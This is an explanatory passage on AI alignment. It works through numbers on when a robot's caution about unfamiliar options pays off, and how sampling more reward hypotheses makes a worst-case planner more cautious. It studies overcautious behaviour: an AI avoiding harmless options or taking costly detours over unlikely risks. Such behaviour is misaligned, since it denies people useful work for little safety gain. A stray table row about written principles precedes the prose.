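| Written principles | The principles; a model can write the training text | Whatever the principles discourage too broadly | Behaviour that neither the text nor the examples convey |

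Whether caution is worthwhile depends on the harm it prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. Suppose a robot meets 20 new kinds of floor in a year, one of them harmful, and each detour reduces its reward by 0.4. Avoiding all 20 loses 8. Asking a person each time, which loses 0.1 per question, and then avoiding only the harmful one loses 2.4 in total. If driving over the harmful floor loses 1, the robot would do best to drive over everything, but if it destroys the robot, a loss of 100, asking is the best policy.

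A longer list of candidates is less likely to leave out the intended goal, but it also makes a worst-case planner more cautious. If Alice's robot is given one more candidate, with a probability of 0.001, under which lava is worth −100, the average value of lava falls only from 0 to −0.1. A planner that draws 50 candidates has a 5% chance of including the new one, while a planner that draws 1,000 has a 63% chance. A planner that includes it will accept almost any detour to avoid the lava. The number of samples therefore partly determines how cautious the robot is.
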